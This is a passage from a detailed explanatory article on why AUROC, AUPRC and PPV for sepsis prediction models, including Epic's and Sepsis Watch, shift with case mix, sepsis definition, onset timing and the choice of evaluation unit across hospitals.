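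A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold. The threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, a benefit that AUROC does not measure. The model also produced about 6,100 false alarms in 38,455 hospital stays, or 33 for each of those 183 patients. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

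Doctors already knew some of what version 1 got right. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 stays at Michigan. AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge and 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. After also excluding scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection.

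*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons and colleagues for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

| Hospital | Sepsis | AUROC |
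|---|---|---|
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model did worse where sepsis was more common. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers' explanation is that sepsis may be hard to tell from the other problems of very sick people.

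The correlation between sepsis incidence and AUROC comes mostly from hospitals A and B. It is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but −0.21 without those two. Hospital H has a lower incidence of sepsis than D, E or F, but its AUROC is also much lower than theirs. Something about the patients at A and B made them hard to rank, and the high rate of sepsis there may not have been the cause.

Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods, so some patients count twice. An average is also a weak guide to any one hospital when the individual values run from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered first-generation models. The company pointed to an independent test of its current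 sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients.

### Version 2 at four sites

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that test in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, replaces the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

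Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters (emergency department visits or hospital stays) between August 2023 and March 2025. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one tertiary centre, a hospital that takes the most complex cases from other hospitals. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance.

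Each site first tuned the model on its own past patients and then switched it on. Version 1 kept running silently so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. They counted a patient as septic if a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics showed that doctors suspected an infection, and a standard organ failure score rose by at least two points. They ignored every prediction made after that moment. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

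| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites and a PPV between 0.07 and 0.14. Its best AUROC was slightly above the range Epic had originally reported. Version 2 also held up much better when Wong and colleagues excluded all scores from after a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture; its AUROC was then between 0.80 and 0.90.

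The comparison probably favours version 2 slightly, because staff saw only its alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch.

The 60% is a share of only the sepsis cases left after exclusions. The model needs a complete blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. A model that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore gives advance warning of at most 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

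### Why the best AUROC came with a lower PPV

MetroHealth has the highest AUROC and specificity of the four, but its PPV is lower than OHSU's because sepsis is less than a third as common there. The PPV formula can put MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity together with OHSU's incidence:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.064) / (0.60 × 0.064 + 0.04 × 0.936) = 0.51

At equal incidence, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be true positives, compared with a quarter of OHSU's. The same calculation gives a PPV of 0.41 for Emory and 0.19 for Michigan, and the sites then rank in the same order by PPV as by AUROC.

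The actual incidence of sepsis matters to the staff who answer the alerts. Per 1,000 encounters, OHSU gets about 39 true alerts and 110 false ones, while MetroHealth gets 11 true and 43 false. An alert at MetroHealth is therefore less likely to be correct, but nurses there have far fewer alerts to answer.

The four systems rank differently again on net benefit. If a hospital will accept nine false alarms for each true positive, the model's net benefit per 1,000 encounters equals about 26 true positives at OHSU, 14 at Emory and 6 each at Michigan and MetroHealth. Michigan has the lowest AUROC in the study and MetroHealth the highest. MetroHealth gains little because it has few sepsis cases to find, and Michigan because the model raises so many false alarms there.

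### One alert threshold for every hospital

The model catches 60% of cases at a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A health system that set one threshold for all its hospitals could get very different results at each. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. At that threshold, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

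AUROC cannot detect this problem because each site calculates it using only its own patients. Adding 20 points to every score at Michigan would leave Michigan's AUROC unchanged. Recalibration could put the sites' scores on a common scale.

Epic's point about local tuning is relevant here because all four sites had already tuned the model. Tuning may well have helped, but AUROC still varied by 0.10 and the threshold by 23 points across the sites. Nobody tested the untuned model at these sites, but Tuttle and colleagues tested it at three hospitals around Boston, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions. At a score of 25, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%.

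### Why AUROC differed

Some researchers choose AUROC because they expect it to be comparable. For example, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a study of hospital models over several years, prefers AUROC to AUPRC on the grounds that it does not depend on incidence. Prevalence does not appear in the AUROC formula, but the score distributions do, and these can differ between hospitals.

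Differences in the patients without sepsis are a likely reason the AUROC varied across the four sites. Their median stay was about 17 hours at Michigan and 24 at OHSU, but only about 5 at Emory and MetroHealth, where many people came to the emergency department and soon went home. Such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Chance does not explain the variation, because the 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.01 either side of each AUROC.

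An invented example shows how much they can matter. Suppose that a model has an AUROC of 0.80 among 1,000 admitted patients, 60 of whom develop sepsis. The hospital then adds 2,000 short emergency visits to the data, none of them with sepsis, and a random patient with sepsis outscores a random visitor 98% of the time. AUROC is an average over the patients without the outcome, so it becomes

AUROC = (940 × 0.80 + 2,000 × 0.98) / 2,940 = 0.92

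The incidence of sepsis has dropped from 6% to 2% and AUROC has risen from 0.80 to 0.92, but the model is no better for the original patients. Suppose also that the alert threshold flags 36 of the patients with sepsis, 150 of the other admitted patients and none of the visitors. Adding the visitors then raises specificity from 84% to 95%, while PPV stays at 36/186, or 19%.

The recalculated PPV of 0.51 for MetroHealth is calculated by assuming that sepsis becomes more common while the kinds of patients with and without sepsis stay the same. Incidence at MetroHealth would also reach 6.4% if the hospital excluded enough of the visits that never set off an alert. Its PPV would then remain 0.20, and its specificity would fall to about 0.84, which is between Michigan's and OHSU's. Using 0.51 is a fair way to remove prevalence from the comparison, but it is not a prediction of the PPV MetroHealth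 would have with OHSU's patients.

A short stay also gives the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers represented each encounter by its scores over the whole stay, and one high score was enough to flag it. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan, 83 at OHSU, 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth, the reverse of the order by AUROC. Four sites are too few to prove a cause, but Tuttle and colleagues also think short stays inflate AUROC for this reason.

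The share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department also varied, from 72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth to 44% at OHSU and 39% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, where a patient may already have a fever or failing kidneys for another reason. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports a similar pattern within a single institution, where 95% of the clinical variables studied had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department but only 38% did in intensive care. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages could exaggerate or understate the contrast by an unknown amount.

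### Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold

The four-site study cannot show whether sensitivity changes with prevalence, because the researchers fixed sensitivity at 60%. Tuttle and colleagues instead kept the threshold at 25 and compared age groups in the same hospitals.

| Age | Sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
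| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

Sepsis is ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest. Sensitivity is nearly twice as high in the oldest group, and specificity is almost a third lower. Older patients with and without sepsis tend to have higher scores, so more of both cross the threshold.

PPV is lowest where sepsis is most common. If sensitivity and specificity were fixed, PPV would rise with incidence. With the youngest group's sensitivity and specificity and an incidence of 7.0%, the formula gives a PPV of 77%, more than five times what the model achieved in patients over 69. A hospital that took its sensitivity and specificity from a population younger than its own patients would badly underestimate its false alarms.

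### Separating case mix from model failure

A lower AUROC at a new hospital may mean that its patients are more similar in risk or that the model's weights are wrong for them. Statistical methods for separating these causes start from how widely risk varies among patients. Even a perfect model ranks patients badly if their true risks all lie between 4% and 6%, but ranking is easy if half have a risk near zero and the rest have a risk of 50%.

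Researchers measure the spread by the standard deviation of the linear predictor, the weighted sum that a logistic regression converts into a probability. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a change in spread using a model with one predictor and an AUROC of 0.92. In a second population, the predictor had the same effect but patients varied less, with a spread three-quarters as large. AUROC fell to 0.88 although the model was still correct.

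In a third population, patients varied more and the predictor was weaker. AUROC stayed at 0.92 because the effects of these two changes cancelled out. The model's predictions were too extreme, but anyone who looked only at AUROC would have concluded that it had transferred perfectly. The simulation fixed prevalence at 50% in all three populations, so none of this was due to differences in prevalence.

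The remedy is to estimate the AUROC the model would have in the new hospital if its predicted risks were correct. Vergouwe and colleagues proposed benchmarks of this kind, and Debray and colleagues built a framework around the same idea, in which researchers compare the two populations, test the model, and then interpret the result in light of the comparison. To calculate the main benchmark, the model-based concordance, a researcher uses each new patient's predicted risk to simulate an outcome. A patient with a 30% risk gets the outcome in about 30 of 100 simulations. The benchmark is the AUROC for these simulated outcomes. It depends on the new patients' characteristics but not on their actual outcomes.

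Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, use a formula instead of random draws. For any patients i and j, the chance that i has the outcome and j doesn't is pᵢ × (1 − pⱼ). Adding these chances over all pairs, in both orders, gives the expected number of comparisons between a patient with the outcome and one without, so

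Model-based concordance = (sum over pairs with pᵢ > pⱼ + half the sum over ties) / sum over all pairs

In the earlier example of two clinics, smokers have a 30% risk of lung disease and others have a 5% risk. These risks give an expected AUROC of 0.72 where half the patients smoke and 0.66 where one in ten does. If researchers observed an AUROC of 0.66 at the second clinic, case mix would account for the entire drop. If they observed 0.60, the remaining 0.06 would be due to the model or to chance.

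Nieboer and colleagues applied the benchmark to a model that predicts death within six months of a head injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial they built it on and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. The table shows three of those studies, labelled with the researchers' codes. The last column gives the AUROC after refitting the model's weights to the new patients.

| Study | Observed | Expected if the model is correct | Refitted |
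|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The model scored slightly below 0.71 in both SLIN and HIT II. That was about as good as could be expected in SLIN, where the patients were more similar to one another. The HIT II patients varied more, so a correct model would have reached 0.77 there. New weights recover half of that shortfall. The other half suggests that age, motor response (how well a patient moves on command or in reaction to pain) and pupil reactions were less predictive of survival in HIT II; they were more predictive in APOE.

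Van Klaveren and colleagues also recalibrate the predictions to the new data and then recalculate the benchmark, so that it reflects the model's errors as well as the case mix. They fitted a similar head-injury model to 1,716 patients in Europe, where its expected AUROC was 0.85. For 3,135 patients elsewhere, the benchmark was 0.83 before recalibration and 0.78 after. Case mix thus explains 0.02 of the decline, and the model's poor fit explains 0.05.

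Their method also helps with small hospitals, where AUROC varies a lot by chance. In simulated centres of 200 patients, the ordinary AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.048. The recalibrated benchmark reduced this to 0.023 by using information from the other centres. However, it also pulls the estimates for unusual centres towards the average, so the best centres look worse than they are and the worst look better.

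Readers need to check which two numbers a study subtracts. Nieboer and van Klaveren define the difference between the benchmarks in the old and new populations as the effect of case mix, and the difference between the benchmark and the observed AUROC in the new population as the effect of the model. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* attributes the second difference to case mix instead.

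This method is hard to apply to Epic's model because, as Tuttle and colleagues note, the model's score is not an absolute probability. Each hospital would first have to work out what risk each score corresponds to. An easier check would be to compare the sites on similar patients, for example only those who stayed at least a day. Wong and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not separate sepsis in the emergency department from sepsis on the wards or in intensive care.

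Direct evidence from real patients that case mix affects AUROC is less consistent than the theory suggests. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations for predicting* cardiovascular disease, a meta-analysis, found higher AUROCs in studies where patients varied more in age and total cholesterol, but lower ones where they varied more in HDL cholesterol. The trend towards higher AUROCs in more varied groups appeared only in women.

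### Sepsis Watch in four emergency departments

Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University, shows the same conflict between measures. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it without local tuning on 205,005 visits to four Summa Health emergency departments in Ohio. The departments in Akron and Barberton are attached to hospitals, and those in Green and Wadsworth stand alone. The sepsis rates come from an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*.

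| | Akron | Barberton | Wadsworth | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 3.83% | 3.70% | 1.92% | 1.05% |
| Median stay | 6.4 hours | 4.0 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.960 |
| AUPRC | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.216 | 0.177 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 23.9% | 23.1% | 20.1% | 16.3% |

Green has the best AUROC and the worst AUPRC. AUPRC and PPV rise with the sepsis rate from site to site, while AUROC is higher at the two stand-alone departments, where visits are short and few patients need intensive care. Converting Green's PPV to Akron's sepsis rate raises it from 16% to about 42%, though this is approximate because the study counted alerts rather than patients. As with MetroHealth, the higher figure may be largely due to patients whom the model could easily distinguish from those with sepsis.

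Valan and colleagues describe the variation between sites as small. That is debatable for AUROC, since the model ranks 9.4% of pairs in the wrong order at Barberton and 4.0% at Green. They also cite Lyons and colleagues as finding a worse AUROC where sepsis was less common, but Lyons and colleagues found the reverse.

Their claim is stronger for the alert threshold. A threshold of 0.9, on the model's scale from 0 to 1, gave similar sensitivity in all four departments (55% at Akron and Barberton, 52% at Wadsworth and 58% at Green), although PPV ranged from 17% to 26%. These departments belong to one health system and the study covered only the first 36 hours of each visit, so the patients with sepsis were probably more alike than those at Epic's four sites.

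## One sepsis model under three definitions of sepsis

No laboratory test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to the hospital record. Different rules identify different patients, so the people who evaluate a model partly decide how common the outcome is when they choose a rule. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) used three such rules to evaluate the same scores from version 2 of Epic's model, for the same patients at the same hospitals.

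The scores cover 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, between March and August 2024. About two-thirds were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not change what staff did.

Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research and the one Wong and colleagues used at their four sites, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. SEP-1, which the US government uses to report on hospital quality, requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

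| | SEP-1 | ASE | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2,366 | 3,881 | 5,832 |
| Incidence | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AUPRC | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| AUPRC / incidence | 13 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Calibration error | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours | 4.1 hours |

The model performs best on SEP-1 by AUROC and on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC. Dutta and colleagues summarise performance as highest for Sepsis-3, the definition they had trained the model on, but that is true of AUPRC, not AUROC. Dividing AUPRC by incidence restores the AUROC order, although the highest possible ratio also depends on incidence. Incidence does not fully explain the differences in AUPRC. ASE is more common than SEP-1 but has a lower AUPRC, because the model is much worse at ranking patients with ASE above those without it.

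### How a definition changes AUROC

Duplicating records does not change AUROC, but changing the definition of sepsis can, because it moves patients from one outcome group to the other. At least 3,466 patients have sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. They are 59% of the Sepsis-3 cases, so removing them can greatly change that group. They have little effect on the group they join, about 193,000 patients without sepsis, because they make up only 2% of it.

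An invented example shows how this can raise AUROC while lowering AUPRC. Suppose a model flags 110 of 1,000 patients: all ten with severe sepsis, ten of the 20 with mild sepsis, and 90 of the 970 others.

| | Severe and mild cases count | Only severe cases count |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67% | 100% |
| Specificity | 91% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| PPV | 18% | 9% |
| AUPRC | 0.13 | 0.09 |

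The narrower definition drops the cases that the model missed, so AUROC rises. It also turns ten true alarms into false ones.

Something like this may have happened with SEP-1. Its patients were sicker, and 22% of them died in hospital, compared with 19% under ASE and 14% under Sepsis-3. (The number of deaths printed for Sepsis-3 would make its rate 9%.) Timing probably helped too. Dutta and colleagues gave each encounter its highest score before onset, or before discharge if there was no sepsis. ASE cases typically began 1.7 hours after arrival, so their highest score came from only a handful.

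### When sepsis starts

Sepsis-3 does not fix the hour at which sepsis begins, so studies that use it can still define onset differently. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compares three interpretations from the literature, with three kinds of model trained on intensive care records for each. The table gives the models' AUROCs.

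| Onset | Decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Whichever came first | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

The decision trees perform best in every row. But the survival model in the second row outperforms the decision trees in the third, so a reader comparing two papers that define sepsis differently could easily pick the worse model.

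Much of the second row's advantage came from patient selection. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who became septic within four hours of entering intensive care, and the number excluded depended on the definition of sepsis. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three definitions, the second row's lead over the third shrank from 0.040–0.064 to 0.012–0.022.

These differences also affect pooled AUROCs. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and reported a pooled AUROC of 0.913, but estimated that a comparable model's AUROC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. That range reflects differences between evaluations as well as between models, because the studies varied in sepsis definition, setting and prediction window.

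### Calibration and net benefit

The Epic model's scores are not probabilities, so Dutta and colleagues checked calibration by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and comparing them with how often sepsis occurred. The average gap was smallest for Sepsis-3, at 0.05, which they interpreted as better agreement.

Differences in incidence alone could produce that order. If the rescaled scores are too high for nearly everyone, the error is the average score minus the incidence. Adding the incidence back to the error gives about 0.08 under all three definitions, as expected from a single set of scores. The error is also large for such a rare outcome, since a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an error of only 0.03 under Sepsis-3.

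Decision curves showed more standardised net benefit for SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 than for ASE, but only at low decision thresholds. This is because net benefit is above zero only if the PPV exceeds the decision threshold. At a score of 9, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity under Sepsis-3, the PPV was 11.4%, so the alerts are worth having only if a clinician will accept about eight false alarms per case. The corresponding PPVs were 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for ASE, or about 14 and 16 false alarms per case. No score gave a PPV above 50%.

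A decision curve also requires calibrated probabilities, because the threshold determines both which patients the model flags and how heavily false positives count. If the scores are too high, the model flags too many patients at each threshold, and recalibrating the scores would probably increase the net benefit.

### From the least urgent patients to the most urgent

Nurses in American emergency departments sort arriving patients into triage groups by urgency. Dutta and colleagues reported results for four of these groups. These are the figures under Sepsis-3.

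| Triage group | Encounters | Sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC / incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | 25,534 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 34 |
| Urgent | 96,182 | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.15 | 8.3 |
| Emergent | 53,647 | 5.0% | 0.86 | 0.26 | 5.2 |
| Immediate | 1,245 | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.9 |

The model's AUROC is highest for the least urgent patients and its AUPRC is highest for those who need a doctor immediately, so the choice of metric would change which patients a hospital trusts the model with most.

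AUROC falls because of case mix. Nearly all of the most urgent patients have alarming vital signs, whether or not they have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern across parts of the hospital. For predicting sepsis within eight hours of each score, AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

AUPRC rises because the higher incidence outweighs the poorer ranking. If scores follow normal curves of equal width, as in Pinker's simulation, and the threshold catches 60% of cases in each group, an AUROC of 0.95 means false alarms for 1.9% of patients without sepsis. An AUROC of 0.74 means false alarms for 26%, 13 times the rate. But sepsis is 155 times as common in the most urgent group, so the PPV still rises from 3.6% to 34%.

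The least urgent group had only 30 cases, and its AUPRC could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.10. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, only one patient met the ASE definition, and the AUROC was 0.04 with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Resampling the data can only repeat that one sepsis case, so the narrow interval doesn't indicate how well the model would rank the next one.

### Why the pooled AUROC looks better than the wards

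Under Sepsis-3, the pooled AUROC is 0.89. The AUROC is 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who account for 74% of the sepsis cases. It is 0.80 for direct admissions and 0.84 for admissions after an operation. Among the larger encounter types, only visits that ended with the patient going home have an AUROC above the pooled figure, at 0.92.

The pooled figure is higher because AUROC is an average over pairs of patients, and the two patients in a pair can come from different groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, a paper on bias in medical data, gives the formula for two groups, and it extends to any number (*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022)):

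Pooled AUROC = Σ (share of cases in group g) × (share of non-cases in group h) × AUROC(g, h)

Here AUROC(g, h) compares cases from group g with non-cases from group h, and the sum runs over every combination. In the Mass General Brigham counts, only 20% of pairs match two patients with the same type of encounter. About 52% set an admitted emergency patient with sepsis against somebody without sepsis who went home. The pairs within a type have an average AUROC of about 0.79, so the pairs across types must average about 0.92:

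0.20 × 0.79 + 0.80 × 0.92 ≈ 0.89

Much of the pooled figure therefore reflects how well the model separates people who are ill enough to stay from those who are not, a distinction ward nurses do not need help making.

Pooling can also make a good model look worse. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that inconsistent scores between groups can lower the pooled AUROC even if the ranking within each group is good. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct an extreme case, which can be pictured as three wards of equal size where half the patients in each have the outcome. One model ranks patients perfectly within each ward, but scores everyone on the second ward above everyone on the first, and everyone on the third higher still. Its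 pooled AUROC is 0.67, lower than that of a mediocre model with an AUROC of 0.71 both within and between wards. If only two of the wards are combined, in any proportions, the first model has the higher AUROC.

Which AUROC to use depends on how the hospital uses the scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider an average of the separate AUROCs appropriate if staff rank patients only within a group, and the pooled AUROC appropriate if they rank all patients together. Using a single alert threshold for the whole hospital is closer to ranking all patients together, but even then the pooled AUROC holds only for that hospital's mix of patients.

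### Counting patients or predictions

Epic's model produces almost 200 scores during a two-day stay, and an evaluator can count either stays or scores. Tuttle and colleagues did both for the same 31,951 hospitalisations.

For the hospitalisation-level analysis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. For the prediction-level analysis, they took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours.

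| | Per hospitalisation | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a score of 25 | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

PPV drops when each prediction is scored separately because alerts earlier than the last eight hours before sepsis count as false positives. If a patient sets off an alert in ten different hours, only three of them within that window, the hospitalisation counts as one true positive, but the individual predictions count as three true positives and seven false positives.

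Tuttle and colleagues think the 0.86 makes the model look better than it is. The method takes a score from the hours before onset, which requires knowing when onset will come, and it ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis set off earlier. However, their own 0.62 is hard to compare with other studies' results. They calculated AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so a patient in the third hour is never compared with one in the fiftieth. Wong and colleagues found between 0.75 and 0.86 per prediction with a four-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour window. If those teams pooled predictions from all hours, their figures include many easy comparisons between the first hours, when most sepsis begins, and later days, when fewer cases do. Training the model locally could also explain some of the gap.

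The evaluator also sets the prevalence by choosing the length of the window. A longer window turns some false alerts into true ones, although the model's scores stay the same. At MetroHealth, the PPV per prediction rose from 2% when Wong and colleagues counted sepsis within four hours to 5% within twelve hours and 24% at any time in the stay, while AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.85 to 0.83 over the same windows.

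Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it goes off, to spare staff repeated alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and the mute then suppresses the alerts closer to onset.

### Three evaluations of one model in Berlin

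Tuttle and colleagues think that taking the highest score of each stay inflates AUROC, but in other data it can lower AUROC. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a neural network trained on American intensive care records and tested on BerlinICU, a set of 40,132 stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin, of which 10.3% involved sepsis. AUROC was 0.67 when calculated from every hourly prediction with a six-hour window, about the same from each patient's highest score, and 0.61 from one prediction six hours before onset.

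Patients without sepsis have no onset, so the researchers had to decide where their records should end. They first followed these patients to discharge or for seven days, then instead gave each one an artificial end point copied from the onset time of a patient with sepsis. The change raised the AUROC for highest scores by 0.08 and hardly changed the other two.

The reason is again the length of stay. If each hourly score had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 12-hour record would have an 11% chance of crossing it at least once, and a 72-hour record a 52% chance. Real scores are not independent, so the effect is smaller. In Berlin, patients without sepsis had longer records than patients with it, so they looked riskier than they were. At the hospitals around Boston, half of the patients without sepsis went home within five hours, which made them look safer.

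The Berlin researchers prefer to use every hourly prediction, because staff monitor patients continuously and want to know whether the current alert is right. Using every prediction also lets them count the alarms. To catch 80% of the periods before sepsis, the model would have sounded an alarm 0.55 times an hour for each patient without sepsis. With a four-hour mute, the rate fell to 0.14, which is still more than three false alarms per patient per day.

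### Predictions made before treatment

An alert is of little use if the doctor has already acted. In the Michigan data on version 1 of Epic's model, Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of cases, clinicians ordered fluids, antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) used a survey of 153 clinicians to compare Sepsis-3 onset times with the times at which the clinicians would treat.

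Version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when scores from after the first such order were excluded, partly because less information was available earlier in the stay. The AUROC of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

Dutta and colleagues applied the same method to version 2. Excluding scores generated after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not reduce performance under Sepsis-3. Excluding scores generated after the first lactate order lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38.

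Taking information away from a model should not improve its precision, so the set of patients probably changed. Doctors order lactate when they are worried about a patient, so an analysis that kept only encounters with a lactate order would leave out most people with minor complaints. Sepsis would then be more common and harder to pick out among the remaining patients. The results are very close to those of the most urgent triage group, which had an AUROC of 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.34.

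Wong and colleagues kept patients who had no lactate order and used all their scores up to sepsis onset or discharge. Excluding scores recorded after the lactate order lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 at any site. This is better evidence that version 2 does not depend on doctors' suspicion of sepsis, because both calculations used the same patients.

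## The claim that precision-recall area is better for rare outcomes

Many researchers use AUPRC instead of AUROC when an outcome is rare. AUPRC changes with prevalence, which makes it a poor way to compare performance across hospitals, but researchers mostly use it to choose between models tested on the same patients. Prevalence is then the same for every model, so the claim that AUPRC is better for this purpose has to be judged on other grounds.

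### Where the claim comes from

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) compares two algorithms on a cancer detection data set with few cancers. Both look close to perfect and about equally good on the ROC plot, but on the precision-recall plot one is clearly better and both have a lot of room to improve.

The difference arises because so many patients do not have cancer. Suppose that 100 patients have cancer and 10,000 do not, and that two models each find 80 of the cancers, one with 300 false positives and the other with 100. Their false positive rates (1 − specificity) are 3% and 1%, which are hard to tell apart on a plot. Their precisions are 21% and 44%.

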